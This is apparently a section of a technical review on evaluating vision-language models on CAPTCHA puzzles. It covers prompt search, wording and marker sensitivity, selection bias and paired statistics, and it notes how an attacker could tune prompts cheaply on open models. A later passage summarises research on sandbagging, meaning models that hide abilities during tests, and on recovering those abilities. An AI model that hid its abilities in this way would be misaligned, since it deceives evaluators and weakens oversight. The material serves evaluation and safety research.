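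Each search used 150 training and 150 validation items over 20 rounds, which required roughly 6,000 answers from the model being tuned. With a search that used the pictures, Qwen3.5-4B averaged 75.0% on the full test sets of eight benchmarks, compared with 72.0% for the best search that didn't. The average advantage across four models was 2.4 points. OPRO, one of the older methods, averaged 25.1% on charts with Qwen3.5-4B, where the others scored between 75% and 82%. Its results varied enormously over three runs, so a single failed search is weak evidence of what prompts can do.

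A search can also change the pictures in a prompt. *Multimodal Prompt Optimization* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) pairs the instruction with a reference picture that stays the same for every question. After each round of failures, a language model rewrites the instruction and describes how the picture should change. An image generator then makes a new picture, edits the old one or blends several. To save model calls, the search gives each new prompt a provisional score based on that of the prompt it was derived from, since prompts that scored well tended to produce others that scored well (a correlation of 0.88).

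A search runs for 13 rounds, with about nine new prompts per round and 100 answers per prompt, so it requires nearly 12,000 answers. On diseased leaves, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 42.2% with a simple hand-written prompt, 69.0% with the best text-only search and 76.4% with this method. Its score rose from 47.9% to 78.6% on bird species, but by only three points on questions about medical scans.

When Choi and colleagues removed the reference picture from the winning leaf prompt, the score fell to 55.6%, well below the text-only search's score. The instruction had come to depend on the picture, so the 55.6% doesn't measure how much text alone can achieve.

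*Evolutionary Prompt Optimization Discovers Emergent Multimodal Reasoning Strategies in Vision-Language Models* (Bharthulwar, Rho and Brown, 2025) reports relative gains of up to about 50% on selected visual tasks. Some of the evolved prompts made the model write Python programs to process the image, so the results partly reflect tool use.

### Changed rankings on HELM

If a prompt helps some models more than others, a leaderboard that uses only that prompt can rank them wrongly. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on seven text benchmarks from HELM, a widely used suite for comparing language models. The study ran six models with HELM's own prompt and with four alternatives, two of them from automated search.

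When each model used its best prompt, the rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4o rose from 81.1% to 90.7% and overtook Gemini 2.0 Flash, which barely moved from 84.0%. Other changes are less certain. On MMLU-Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 0.8 points behind o3 Mini to 2.2 points ahead, but each score has a margin of error of about three points. Aali and colleagues also picked each model's best prompt by its test score, which favours prompts that scored well by chance.

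Search added almost nothing to the average score beyond the gain from asking for step-by-step reasoning. HELM's prompt averaged 60.5%, a plain prompt in the new format 61.4%, and a request for step-by-step reasoning 66.2%. The two search methods averaged 66.3%. Both ran small searches, with 13 or 16 trials scored on at most 100 validation questions. For MMLU-Pro, they had only 35 validation questions, and the prompt MIPROv2 chose for Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5%, below both the reasoning prompt (68.5%) and HELM's original (64.7%).

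### The luck in a best score

Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts, each with a true success rate of 50%. If each prompt is tested on 50 puzzles, its score has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or 7.1 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is 50 + 1.87 × 7.1, or about 63%. The winning prompt's expected score on held-out puzzles is still 50%, so the apparent 13-point gain is entirely due to chance.

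The expected best score depends on how many prompts compete and how many puzzles each one gets:

| Puzzles per prompt | Best of 5 prompts | Best of 20 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 68% | 79% |
| 50 | 58% | 63% |
| 500 | 53% | 54% |

These figures assume that the prompts succeed and fail independently. Prompts tested on the same puzzles usually succeed or fail on many of the same ones, which makes the bias smaller. If their results had a correlation of 0.75, the best of 20 prompts on 50 puzzles would score about 57% on average.

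Giummarra and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the gain that luck alone would produce:

apparent gain ≈ (σ/√n) × √(2 ln k)

Here k is the number of prompts, n is the number of tasks, and σ is the standard deviation of the gain across tasks. The rule tends to overestimate. With σ = 0.5, it gives 67% for the 20 equal prompts instead of 63%.

The effect also appeared in the results of SkillOpt, a method that edits a page of written advice for the model. SkillOpt made 20 attempts to improve DeepSeek's score on 50 maths problems, and gained 6.0 points on those problems but only 0.4 on the test set. In a simulation of 20 attempts with no real improvement, the typical best gain was 6.2 points. GEPA also gained 6.0 points on maths, but it had compared only three candidates on 100 problems, where luck would typically produce a gain of 1.9. Most of GEPA's gain carried over to the test set.

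Other searches also vary in how much of the gain persists. In one configuration of *SPLICE* (2026), another search method, the winning prompt gained 5.9 points on the tasks used to select it but only 0.1 on the test. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), the average gain of 17 edited prompts shrank only from 7.9 points to 5.2.

A small validation set can also hide a real difference between prompts. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes two prompts that tied at 16 out of 24 during development but differed by more than eight points on 120 held-out examples.

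Luck matters less when prompts really do differ. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, split the expected spread in prompt scores into two parts. For N prompts, each answering one question M times, it is:

(N − 1)/N² × Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + 1/N × Σ (pₙ − p̄)²

Here pₙ is prompt n's true success rate and p̄ is the average of those rates. The first term is noise, which shrinks as the number of answers grows. The second is the true difference between prompts, which a search needs in order to find a better one. The scores of the 20 equal prompts differ only because of noise, so whichever prompt is selected scored highest by luck.

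Adding more questions reduces noise but can also shrink the true differences between prompts, because a prompt that helps on one question may hurt on another. Gao, Wang and colleagues found this on competition maths, where a search over 30 questions made no progress. A search over two questions that responded strongly to the prompt produced an instruction that also helped on other maths benchmarks. This is a reason to search one CAPTCHA type at a time, since a rule about top faces should help with most dice puzzles but not with sliders.

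### When every candidate scores zero

If every prompt has a success rate of zero, both terms in the formula are zero and all candidates tie. GEPA keeps a revision only if its score improves, so it would discard every revision, including any that brought the model closer to the answer. It would also usually miss a prompt that raised the true success rate from zero to 2%, because that prompt would still score zero on a batch of five puzzles 90% of the time.

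On Singhvi and colleagues' skin tone task, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored zero with the hand-written prompt. It still scored zero in all three trials after automated search with GEPA and after a random search over solved examples. MIPROv2 raised the score to 9.0%, and SIMBA raised it to 83.2% with the same training data. An evaluator who had run only GEPA could have concluded from its failure that the model couldn't judge skin tone.

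The random search may have failed for a related reason. Aali and colleagues describe it as building its examples from the model's correct answers, so it has no examples to use when the model gets nothing right.

Written feedback can help a prompt search get past a score of zero. For a dice puzzle, feedback such as "your total was 92, the answer is 69, and panel three contains 11, not 17" would point to a misread panel. Agrawal and colleagues tested a similar approach with GPT-4o on 35 programming tasks, asking it to write GPU code that ran faster than a standard version. At first, almost none of its programs were faster. With compiler errors and relevant pages from technical manuals as feedback, GEPA raised the share above 20%. However, the search used the same 35 tasks as the scoring, so this isn't a held-out result.

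The other remedy is to give partial credit. Suppose a puzzle allows an error of 15 pixels, and three prompts lead a model to miss the target by 300, 120 and 40 pixels. All three fail, but a score based on distance ranks the third highest, so the search can build on it. An evaluator could likewise count the correct clicks in Click_Order or the correctly marked squares in Patch_Select, or measure how far a dice total is from the right one.

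*Ranking-PE* (2026) evolved prompts for a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on chest X-rays, selecting them either for plain accuracy or for a graded score of how well the model ranked the images. It measured how often the model ranked an X-ray with a disease above one without it. The original prompt scored 68.0%, as did prompts selected for accuracy, while prompts selected for ranking reached 73.8%. Although the model wasn't starting from zero, accuracy alone gave the search too little information to improve on the original prompt.

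Partial credit can also reward prompts that don't help the model solve the puzzle. If targets are spread evenly over a square picture 1,000 pixels wide, random clicks miss by 521 pixels on average, while always clicking the centre misses by 383. A search that minimised distance could therefore settle on a prompt that makes the model click the centre regardless of what the puzzle shows. For this reason, the final test should use the CAPTCHA's real pass-or-fail rule.

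An evaluator has the answers and can therefore give both written feedback and partial credit. An attacker would first have to collect puzzles and solve them.

### Moving a prompt to another model

Some of a search's benefit usually carries over to other models. When Agrawal and colleagues tuned prompts on Qwen3-8B and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini, the larger model gained 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 from prompts tuned on itself. The chest X-ray prompts transferred less well. A prompt evolved on MedGemma-4B raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 68.0% to 70.2%, about two-fifths of the gain from a search run on Qwen3-VL-8B itself.

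Liu, Ma and colleagues tested prompts from three other vision-language models on Qwen3.5-4B, where they averaged between 71.5% and 73.1%. They note that all three beat a prompt that TextGrad, an older method, had tuned on Qwen3.5-4B itself (70.3%). But the best older method reached 72.0%, higher than at least one of the transferred prompts.

Results on text and chess are more mixed. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found that transferred prompts helped in 31 of 49 pairings and hurt in 16. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) measured an average loss of 1.4% on a test of logical inference. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), gains usually shrank on the new model and occasionally became losses.

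An attacker could therefore search for prompts cheaply on an open model and often get some benefit on an expensive closed one. Partial transfer also biases evaluations, because a prompt tuned on one model and then used to rank several will tend to favour the model it was tuned on.

### Little evidence on adversarial images

Researchers have rarely run automated prompt searches on the pictures that security evaluations use, and none of the CAPTCHA studies described earlier reports one. Fehrensen and Hubler refined their prompts over several rounds, but they describe no algorithm for choosing among them. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts by hand for visual illusions and reached 90.5% on 630 pictures with Claude Opus 4.6 (*Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*). They also processed the pictures and took a vote over five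 answers, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts.

The closest case is *UC-VLM* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a detector of AI-generated pictures. Tan and colleagues first tried three hand-written prompts with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Chameleon, a set of real and generated pictures. Asking for "Authentic" or "Generated" gave 55.5% accuracy, "Real" or "Fake" gave 59.8%, and a four-step inspection gave 63.6%. They then automated the search. A language model writes a pool of instructions, the program keeps the most accurate, and the language model rewrites those for the next round. The finished detector scores 69.6% or 77.9% on Chameleon, depending on its training data. But Tan and colleagues also trained its vision encoder and language model, so we can't tell from these scores how much the search contributed.

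For CAPTCHAs, the best available substitute for a searched prompt is a hand-written template such as those in *COGNITION*. It fairly represents an attacker who writes one sensible prompt per puzzle type and uses it everywhere. If nobody revised the template after seeing the scores, it also avoids the selection bias of a searched prompt and needs no held-out set. But it is only one candidate, so its failure is weak evidence that no other prompt would work.

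The type of search would matter too. MIPROv2 routinely tries adding solved examples to the prompt, so it could have found the improvement that two examples gave GPT-5 on Rotation_Match. GEPA changes only the instructions. With every score at zero, it would have needed feedback that revealed the mistake, such as the size and direction of each error.

*COGNITION* has too few puzzles for a proper prompt search. The visual studies used 300 to 500 examples per task, not counting any final test set, which is several times the number in *COGNITION*'s largest puzzle type. Chen and colleagues' puzzle generator would supply enough puzzles for the seven types it covers.

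## How much scores move when only wording or marking changes

Evaluators need to know how much rewording a question can change a score, as well as how much a prompt search can raise it, because two published results may differ only through wording. Most of the CAPTCHA studies compared only two or three prompts, so the best measurements come from ordinary visual benchmarks, which are mostly multiple-choice.

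### Sixty-one prompts for the same questions

In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) wrote 61 prompts and tested ten models on up to three benchmarks. In the baseline prompt, they told the model to answer directly with the option letter. In others, they misspelled that instruction, asked for reasoning, threatened a penalty or gave the model a role to play. The table shows some of the results on MMMU-Pro, a set of 1,730 questions about pictures, used here with four options each.

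| Prompt | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | InternVL2.5-38B | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 43.1% | 59.3% | 53.5% | 58.3% |
| Baseline, misspelled | 43.6% | 59.6% | 53.7% | 57.2% |
| Baseline, all in capitals | 43.2% | 59.1% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| Reply only with the letter | 43.8% | 59.5% | 52.7% | 55.7% |
| Put the letter on the last line | 42.3% | 57.7% | 66.2% | 65.8% |
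| Act as a careless student | 43.1% | 54.7% | 39.6% | 18.3% |

Misspellings and capitals changed these scores by less than two points. GPT-4o gained 13.5 points when the prompt asked for the answer letter on the last line instead of the letter alone, probably because the last-line version left room to reason before answering. This explanation fits GPT-4o's scores of 64.6% to 68.0% with the four prompts that explicitly asked for reasoning. Ismithdeen and colleagues instead present the gain as the effect of a very slight change in wording.

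They also conclude that step-by-step prompts don't help open models. However, the open models were apparently told to think step by step and then respond only with the letter, which left no room for written reasoning. The last-line prompt is a fairer test, and it lowered both open models' scores slightly.

Guessing would score about 25% on these questions. Gemini scored well below that when playing a careless student, so it probably identified many of the right answers and avoided them.

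Some of the largest drops came from small models copying the prompt. InternVL2.5-1B fell from 60.6% to 37.0% on a video benchmark when the prompt included a penalty threat and specified the format "Answer: $LETTER". The model often wrote that exact text, including the placeholder. Molmo-7B lost 20.5 points on another benchmark when the prompt contained a stray "(A/A/A/A)", which the model repeated as its answer.

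### Changing the question or the marker

Some changes that look like rewording also change the correct answer. Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *PARC*, kept the two kinds apart when they tested 22 open models on seven datasets. "State which animal has longer fur" rewords the original question, while "Which animal has shorter fur?" reverses it. To compare datasets with different numbers of options, they rescaled each score so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 1:

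calibrated accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

This is the formula for scores above chance. The next table converts their averages into ordinary accuracy for a question with two options.

| Version of the question | Calibrated accuracy | Equivalent with two options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| Reworded, three versions | 0.42 to 0.46 | 71% to 73% |
| "Not" added | 0.39 | 69.5% |
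| Opposite adjective | 0.24 | 62% |

Rewording the questions lowered scores by at most 3.5 points on this scale, while using the opposite adjective lowered them by 12.5. An evaluator who counted both as rewording would greatly overstate how sensitive the models are to phrasing. A language model wrote the reworded questions, so a few clumsy versions may account for part of the smaller drop.

Individual answers changed much more often than the averages suggest. With the wordiest version, the models' agreement with their original answers was 0.63 on the calibrated scale, or about 18% of answers changing on a two-option dataset. If accuracy on such a dataset fell by 3.5 points, about 11% of answers would have gone from right to wrong and 7.5% from wrong to right.

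Evaluators can also mark part of a picture in different ways. Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, tested nine models on pictures with marked points. The models had to choose which of two points was nearer the camera or, in a separate task, match a point to the same part of an object in a second picture. The default marker was a small red circle with its label above. The team tried 16 other styles, and accuracy on the same questions changed by up to 21%.

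Changing the markers from red to blue moved Gemini 2.5 Flash ahead of Llama 4 Scout into first place on the depth task. Marker size and label position usually mattered more than colour or shape. These changes are to the image, not the prompt, but an evaluator who draws numbered boxes on a CAPTCHA faces the same problem.

Feng and colleagues showed that larger label text could lift the small InternVL3-8B from fourth to third, above Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scores are all multiples of 1/85, so InternVL3 answered only one more question correctly and Gemini one fewer. With square markers, InternVL3 answered 11 fewer correctly and fell to eighth. Feng and colleagues chose the markers and the sample of questions to move this model's rank, so the example shows what a biased evaluator could do, not how much rankings typically move.

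They also report that every model had at least one marker style with a statistically significant effect. But with 16 independent tests at the 5% level, a model unaffected by marker style would have at least one significant result 56% of the time, so the size of the changes is better evidence of sensitivity.

Newer models' scores still depend on how the evaluator asks. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 77.0% of one kind of question correctly after examples of the same kind, but about 67% after examples of two other kinds. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 62.2% with matching examples and 52% to 53% with the others.

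*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tests four commercial models on eye-test symbols that point in different directions. Adding a decoding rule to the prompt helped only Grok and worsened Claude's and Gemini's results. In its fast mode, Gemini was 96% consistent across repeated runs but only 43% accurate. Repeating a single prompt would have made that low score look reliable without showing whether another prompt could raise it.

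### How much of the change comes from the scorer

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity reported for language models comes from scorers that reject correct answers because of their phrasing. They tested seven models on six text benchmarks with 12 prompts each. When the scorer compared the probabilities of the answer options, Gemma-2's scores on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

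(They also give a range of 17 points under the judge. That is probably a misprint, because 12 scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 points can't be more than about 2.5 points apart.)

The averages stayed stable because changes in individual answers mostly cancelled out. People checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, and on 27% of the questions at least one of the 12 prompts changed whether the answer was correct.

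Hua and colleagues tested no images, but later work shows that scorers can distort results on image benchmarks just as badly. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan, 2026) ran the official scorers of eight benchmarks on answers from five open vision-language models. Changing only the scoring rule moved accuracy by up to 22 points, but had no effect where the models gave clean option letters. The changes came mainly from scorers that guess the intended option when they can't find a clear answer. *Learning to Look* (2026) reports that better answer extraction raised a model's score on 425 questions from 8.9% to 55.1% on the same saved outputs.

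These two image studies show that a scorer can create a large false difference, but they don't show that scoring explains most prompt effects on images. Ismithdeen and colleagues found evidence against that explanation. On MMStar, another image benchmark, their software extracted the same answer a person would have in 99.3% of the GPT-4o replies they checked. GPT-4o still scored 51.0% when told to reply only with the letter and 62.3% when told to put the letter on the last line. Extraction errors are very unlikely to account for that 11-point gap.

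The two findings are compatible, because Hua and colleagues mostly varied phrasing and layout, while the larger effects in *Promptception* came from prompts that changed whether the model reasoned or what role it played.

The prompt given to a language model judge can also affect the score. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), changing the format of a judge's prompt moved its results by more than five points for one pairing of models, while changing the temperature moved them by at most 0.6. A judge usually isn't necessary when answers are short. The rule-based scorer in *ASTERISM* (2026) agreed with a human annotator on 599 of 600 outputs. It takes the last explicit answer in a reply, rejects replies that name several options, and doesn't use the correct answer during extraction.

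### Comparing two prompts puzzle by puzzle

To estimate a prompt effect, an evaluator should run every prompt on every puzzle and compare the results one puzzle at a time. Suppose that two prompts, A and B, give these invented results on 100 puzzles:

| | B right | B wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A right | 53 | 5 |
| A wrong | 15 | 27 |

Prompt A scores 58% and prompt B scores 68%. McNemar's test uses only the 20 puzzles whose result changed. If neither prompt were better, each of those would be equally likely to favour A or B, like a fair coin. The exact p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5:

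p = 2 × [C(20,0) + C(20,1) + … + C(20,5)] / 2²⁰ = 0.04

Here C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k puzzles from 20. If 30 puzzles had gone from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong, the gain would still be 10 points, but the p-value would be 0.20.

Both prompts were tested on the same puzzles, and ignoring that pairing would waste information. A standard test that treats the 58% and 68% as results from two separate sets of puzzles gives a p-value of about 0.14, and their separate 95% intervals overlap (48–67% and 58–76%). Feng and colleagues advise treating models with substantially overlapping intervals as tied, but that rule is too cautious for paired results like these.

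In *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering*, Shah, Balaji and colleagues (2025) applied the exact test to 500 questions with yes/no or numerical answers. They had models add unnecessary detail to each question and used human answers to check that the correct answer stayed the same. Most of the changes in accuracy were significant, with losses of up to 13%. GPT-4o's accuracy did not change significantly on questions it had modified itself.

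### Prompts, puzzles and repeated runs

A puzzle's result can also change when an evaluator runs the same prompt twice. *JudgeSense* (2026) raises this problem for language models used as judges, where disagreement between two wordings includes variation between repeated runs of the same wording. To separate that variation from the effect of wording, an evaluator has to run each prompt on each puzzle several times.

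In another invented set of 100 puzzles, the model always solves 40 and never solves 30, whichever prompt it gets. It solves 15 only with prompt B and 5 only with prompt A. It solves the last 10 half the time with either prompt. The expected scores are 50% for A and 60% for B. Across all runs, the variance of a single result is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, which splits into four parts.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
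| --- | --- | --- |
| Some puzzles are easier than others | 0.1725 | 70% |
| Different puzzles favour different prompts | 0.0475 | 19% |
| Repeated runs give different results | 0.0250 | 10% |
| One prompt is better on average | 0.0025 | 1% |

The average prompt effect is 10 points but makes up only 1% of the variation. The 19% share matters more to an attacker, who could use prompt A on the five puzzles that need it if those puzzles belong to a recognisable type. With only one run per prompt, the second and third rows would be indistinguishable. Two runs of the same prompt would disagree on 5% of the puzzles, while a run of A and a run of B would disagree on 25%.

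*Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (2026) uses a suitable design and tests models that include the GPT-6 generation. Each model sees every scene five times under each wording. This takes 800 calls per wording, which implies 160 scenes. The statistical intervals group the calls by scene because answers about the same scene tend to be alike.

An average score may vary very little between repeated runs. In *Promptception*, the open models' scores on MMStar had a standard deviation of less than 0.3 points over three runs. When the variation is this small, testing more puzzles is a better use of the budget than repeating the same ones many times, although an evaluator still needs a few repeats to measure it.

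### What the COGNITION scores can support

GPT-5 solved one of the ten Click_Order puzzles (10%) with Wang and colleagues' optimised prompt. The 95% Wilson interval for that score is about 2% to 40%. If a site allows three attempts at new puzzles, GPT-5's chance of getting through could be anywhere from 5% to 79%. That range is too wide for a website operator to judge whether this CAPTCHA type is safe from GPT-5.

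The 1.1-point average gain from optimised prompts rests on much more data. Seven configurations on 378 puzzles make 2,646 pairs of attempts. The standard error of the gain depends on how many results changed between prompts:

standard error = √((d − g²) / N)

Here d is the share of pairs that changed in either direction, g is the gain as a fraction (0.011) and N is the number of pairs. Because d can't be calculated from Wang and colleagues' averages, the table uses three assumed values.

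| Share of results that changed | Standard error | 95% interval for the gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.4 points | 0.2 to 2.0 points |
| 10% | 0.6 points | −0.1 to 2.3 points |
| 20% | 0.9 points | −0.6 to 2.8 points |

The gain is statistically significant only if fewer than about 8% of the results changed. In *PARC*, rewording alone changed about 18% of answers on the two-option scale, so it is quite plausible that more than 8% changed here.

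The true intervals are probably wider, because all seven configurations answered the same puzzles. If the changes correlated at 0.2 between models, the standard errors would be almost 50% larger. Averaging by CAPTCHA type, as Wang and colleagues probably did, would add at least another 10%. If 20% of results changed, the interval would then run from about −1.7 to 3.9 points. The data can't show that the optimised prompts helped on average, but they make an average gain above about four points unlikely for these prompts and models.

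Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain of 6.9 points is harder to attribute to chance. It would be statistically significant even after allowing for seven comparisons and for averaging by type, unless more than about a fifth of the model's results changed. GPT-5's gain of 1.3 points is well within the range expected from chance. Anyone with Wang and colleagues' recorded outputs could replace the assumed shares of changed results with actual counts for each model.

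### The best, the mean or the worst prompt

The way a model's scores across many prompts are summarised can change which model looks better. These MMMU-Pro scores for two models come from *Promptception*. The trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest 10% of scores.

| Summary | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5-38B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline prompt | 53.5% | 59.3% |
| Best prompt | 68.0% | 59.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 57.8% | 57.9% |
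| Worst prompt | 39.6% | 52.9% |

GPT-4o leads by eight points with the best prompts and trails by 13 with the worst. Reporting only the best score hides how much work it takes to find that prompt, and luck inflates the score if the evaluator chose the prompt using the same questions. The worst score can depend on a single odd prompt. Without the careless student prompt, GPT-4o's lowest score would be 51.5%. A mean depends on which prompts the evaluator wrote, so adding ten more prompts that ask for reasoning would raise GPT-4o's mean without changing the model.

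If a model plays the attacker, the most relevant score is its best prompt's score on new puzzles, since an attacker can discard the other prompts. For a defender, it is the score of the prompt in use. If users write their own prompts, the defender's lowest score under ordinary prompts also matters.

For every prompt tried, including abandoned ones, a report should give the exact text, score, interval and number of unreadable or refused answers. For each comparison, it should state how many puzzles went from wrong to right, how many went from right to wrong, and how often repeated runs of the same prompt disagreed. Publishing the scoring code and the raw answers for every puzzle and prompt would let readers calculate whichever summary they need and rescore the answers if the parser is faulty. Where the pictures contain markers, Feng and colleagues recommend releasing clean copies with the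 marker coordinates, so that others can test a different marker style.

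## Deciding between a poor prompt and a missing ability

When every prompt has failed, an evaluator may want to conclude that the model can't do the task. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The prompts varied enough to include one that would have worked, if any would.
2. The scorer accepted correct answers.
3. The model tried.
4. No ordinary change to the input, such as a smaller picture, would have helped.

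*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it answers well across typical inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt makes it do so. A reasonable prompt doesn't itself supply the capability. For translating French words, it can ask the model to act as a professional translator but can't include a French-English dictionary. For the dice puzzle, "count the top faces only" would be reasonable, but a list of the panel totals wouldn't. The two solved examples that raised GPT-5's score on Rotation_Match from zero to half would also be reasonable, because they didn't contain the answer to the new puzzle.

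No evaluator can try every reasonable prompt, so many avoid concluding from a low score that a model lacks an ability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) presents its scores as a conservative lower bound. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, treats its own published figures similarly.

How much a failed search should lower an evaluator's confidence depends on how good the search was. Let h be the probability, before testing, that some reasonable prompt works, and s the chance that the search would find such a prompt if one existed. After the search fails, the probability that one exists is:

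h(1 − s) / (1 − hs)

If there is a 50% chance that a model has the ability being tested, a failed search for a prompt that elicits it lowers that chance. The chance falls only to 41% if the search was 30% likely to find a working prompt when the model has the ability, but to 9% if it was 90% likely to find one. Trying twenty paraphrases of one prompt improves the search very little, because they tend to fail together. Trying prompts that state the rule, ask for reasoning, include solved examples or change the answer format would improve it more.

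An evaluator can roughly estimate s by running the same search on tasks where a good prompt is already known. If the search can't find the Rotation_Match improvement, its failure on Dice_Count is little evidence that the model lacks the ability. METR (2024) similarly advises evaluators to try their procedure on a familiar reference model, and suggests testing the procedure on a model with a deliberately hidden ability.

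The other premises need different evidence. To check the scoring, the evaluator can reread the raw answers and make sure that people pass under the same rule. To check whether the model is trying, the evaluator can count refusals and test an easier version of the task in the same format. A model that adds three dice correctly but fails with thirty is probably trying. To check the input, the evaluator has to test other picture sizes and crops, since shrinking the pictures made the hidden words readable.

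### Recovering an ability that is known to be there

Researchers can directly measure how well prompting recovers an ability if they hide the ability themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The password restores full performance, so researchers know how much ability there is to recover.

They then tried to recover the hidden performance by training the model without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the trained model outperformed that weaker model but stayed below its own full performance. Training can therefore also fail to reveal an ability, especially if nobody can supply good answers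 to learn from.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) also tested prompting in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, where sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five language models, two of which sandbagged, and a second team had 160 person-hours to identify them without any training. The second team tried solved examples and 16 other system prompts, some with no obvious connection to the task, such as Bible verses. One sandbagging model gained less from the prompts than two of the honest models. The second team classified only one of the five models correctly.

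Training on one correct solution worked much better, and brought out the full hidden performance of both sandbagging models. But it also raised scores by more than the models had been hiding. On a set of computer security tasks, one sandbagging model gained 36 percentage points from training but only 13 from the password, so the other 23 points can't have been hidden ability. Two honest models also gained 10 points on some tasks. Taylor and colleagues chose the training stage with the largest gain on the evaluation itself, so luck probably added to these figures.

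In tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% after training on one game, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the winning moves.

These experiments used text tasks, and researchers had trained the models to resist elicitation. The results are therefore a worst case for prompting. An ordinary model that measures angles in the wrong direction should be much easier to correct with a prompt.

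### Nine steps, starting with the cheapest

The evaluator should first run the checks whose failure could invalidate later results. For example, if the parser rejects correct answers, every comparison between prompts will partly reflect the parser's errors.

| Step | If the score is now high | If the score is still low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Repair the parser and count refusals separately | The model could already do the task | The model answers this prompt wrongly |
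| 2. Test people on the same pictures with the same scoring rule | People can solve the task as scored | The task needs fixing before further tests |
| 3. Vary the wording | The first wording was a poor one | The failure persists across these wordings |
| 4. Allow more reasoning | The model had too little room to reason | The failure persists up to this reasoning budget |
| 5. Search for prompts and test the winner on held-out puzzles | A better prompt exists | This search found no better prompt |
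| 6. Change the answer format and picture size | The format or size was an obstacle | A missing ability is the best explanation so far |
| 7. Supply the correct answer to one sub-step | The model was failing at that sub-step | At least one other sub-step also fails |
| 8. Add tools | The pipeline can do the task | This pipeline can't do it reliably |
| 9. Train on similar puzzles | The trained model can do the task | This training wasn't enough |

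The score in step 2 is the one people get. A rise in steps 3 to 6 shows that the original model can do more than its first score suggested. Success with tools or training mainly shows what an attacker could build.

Reading thousands of replies by hand is slow. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recommends using AI tools to search transcripts for measurement problems. The International Network adds that evaluators should compare such a tool's labels with human labels on a representative sample.

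METR divides failures into three groups to help evaluators decide what to fix. "Spurious" failures, such as a refusal or a truncated prompt, have an easy fix that works across nearly all tasks, and evaluators should correct them even in the final test. "Real" failures have no obvious fix. Evaluators should work on them using development tasks, but should not correct any that still occur in the final test. "Tradeoffs" have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others.

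The solved examples in *COGNITION* helped GPT-5 on Rotation_Match but hurt it on Patch_Select. An attacker can leave the examples out where they hurt, so this tradeoff matters very little for an attack. It matters much more to someone who needs one prompt for all puzzles.

METR also lists signs that a failure is spurious. The model repeats the same mistake, mostly in the same direction, and an attentive person without special knowledge could notice and correct it. GPT-5's dice totals fit the first sign because they were all too high. METR calls its categories informed guesses and hasn't tested them experimentally, so this sign alone can't establish whether GPT-5's failure was spurious.

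### An illustration with 20 keys

Suppose each picture shows 20 small keys and the solver must click the one with different teeth. This task and all its numbers are invented. Software generates the puzzles, so the evaluator can use the same 100 puzzles for most checks and new ones to test the prompt found by search and the trained model.

| Step | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Direct prompt, before any checks | 4% |
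| 1. Read the replies | 2 refusals and 9 unreadable answers, 3 of which are correct. The score becomes 7% |
| 2. Test people | 94% |
| 3. Try five wordings | 5% to 9% |
| 4. Allow more reasoning | 9%, though the model's text describes the right key in 64 puzzles |
| 5. Search 20 prompts | 14% during the search, 9% on fresh puzzles |
| 6. Ask for fractions instead of pixels | 60% |
| 7. Tell the model which key is different | 92% |
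| 7. Give the centres of all 20 keys instead | 65% |
| 8. Add a magnifying tool | 81% |
| 9. Train on 5,000 puzzles | 95% on new key puzzles |

After the search, none of the more than 25 prompts the evaluator has tried has scored above 9% in a fair test. Yet the model's reasoning describes the right key in 64 puzzles, when guessing would get about five. It would therefore be wrong to report that the model can't find the different key, even though the scores seem to support that conclusion. The search couldn't find the solution because every candidate prompt had to ask for pixels, the only format the parser accepted. When the evaluator asks for fractions and converts them in the scorer, the score rises to 60%.

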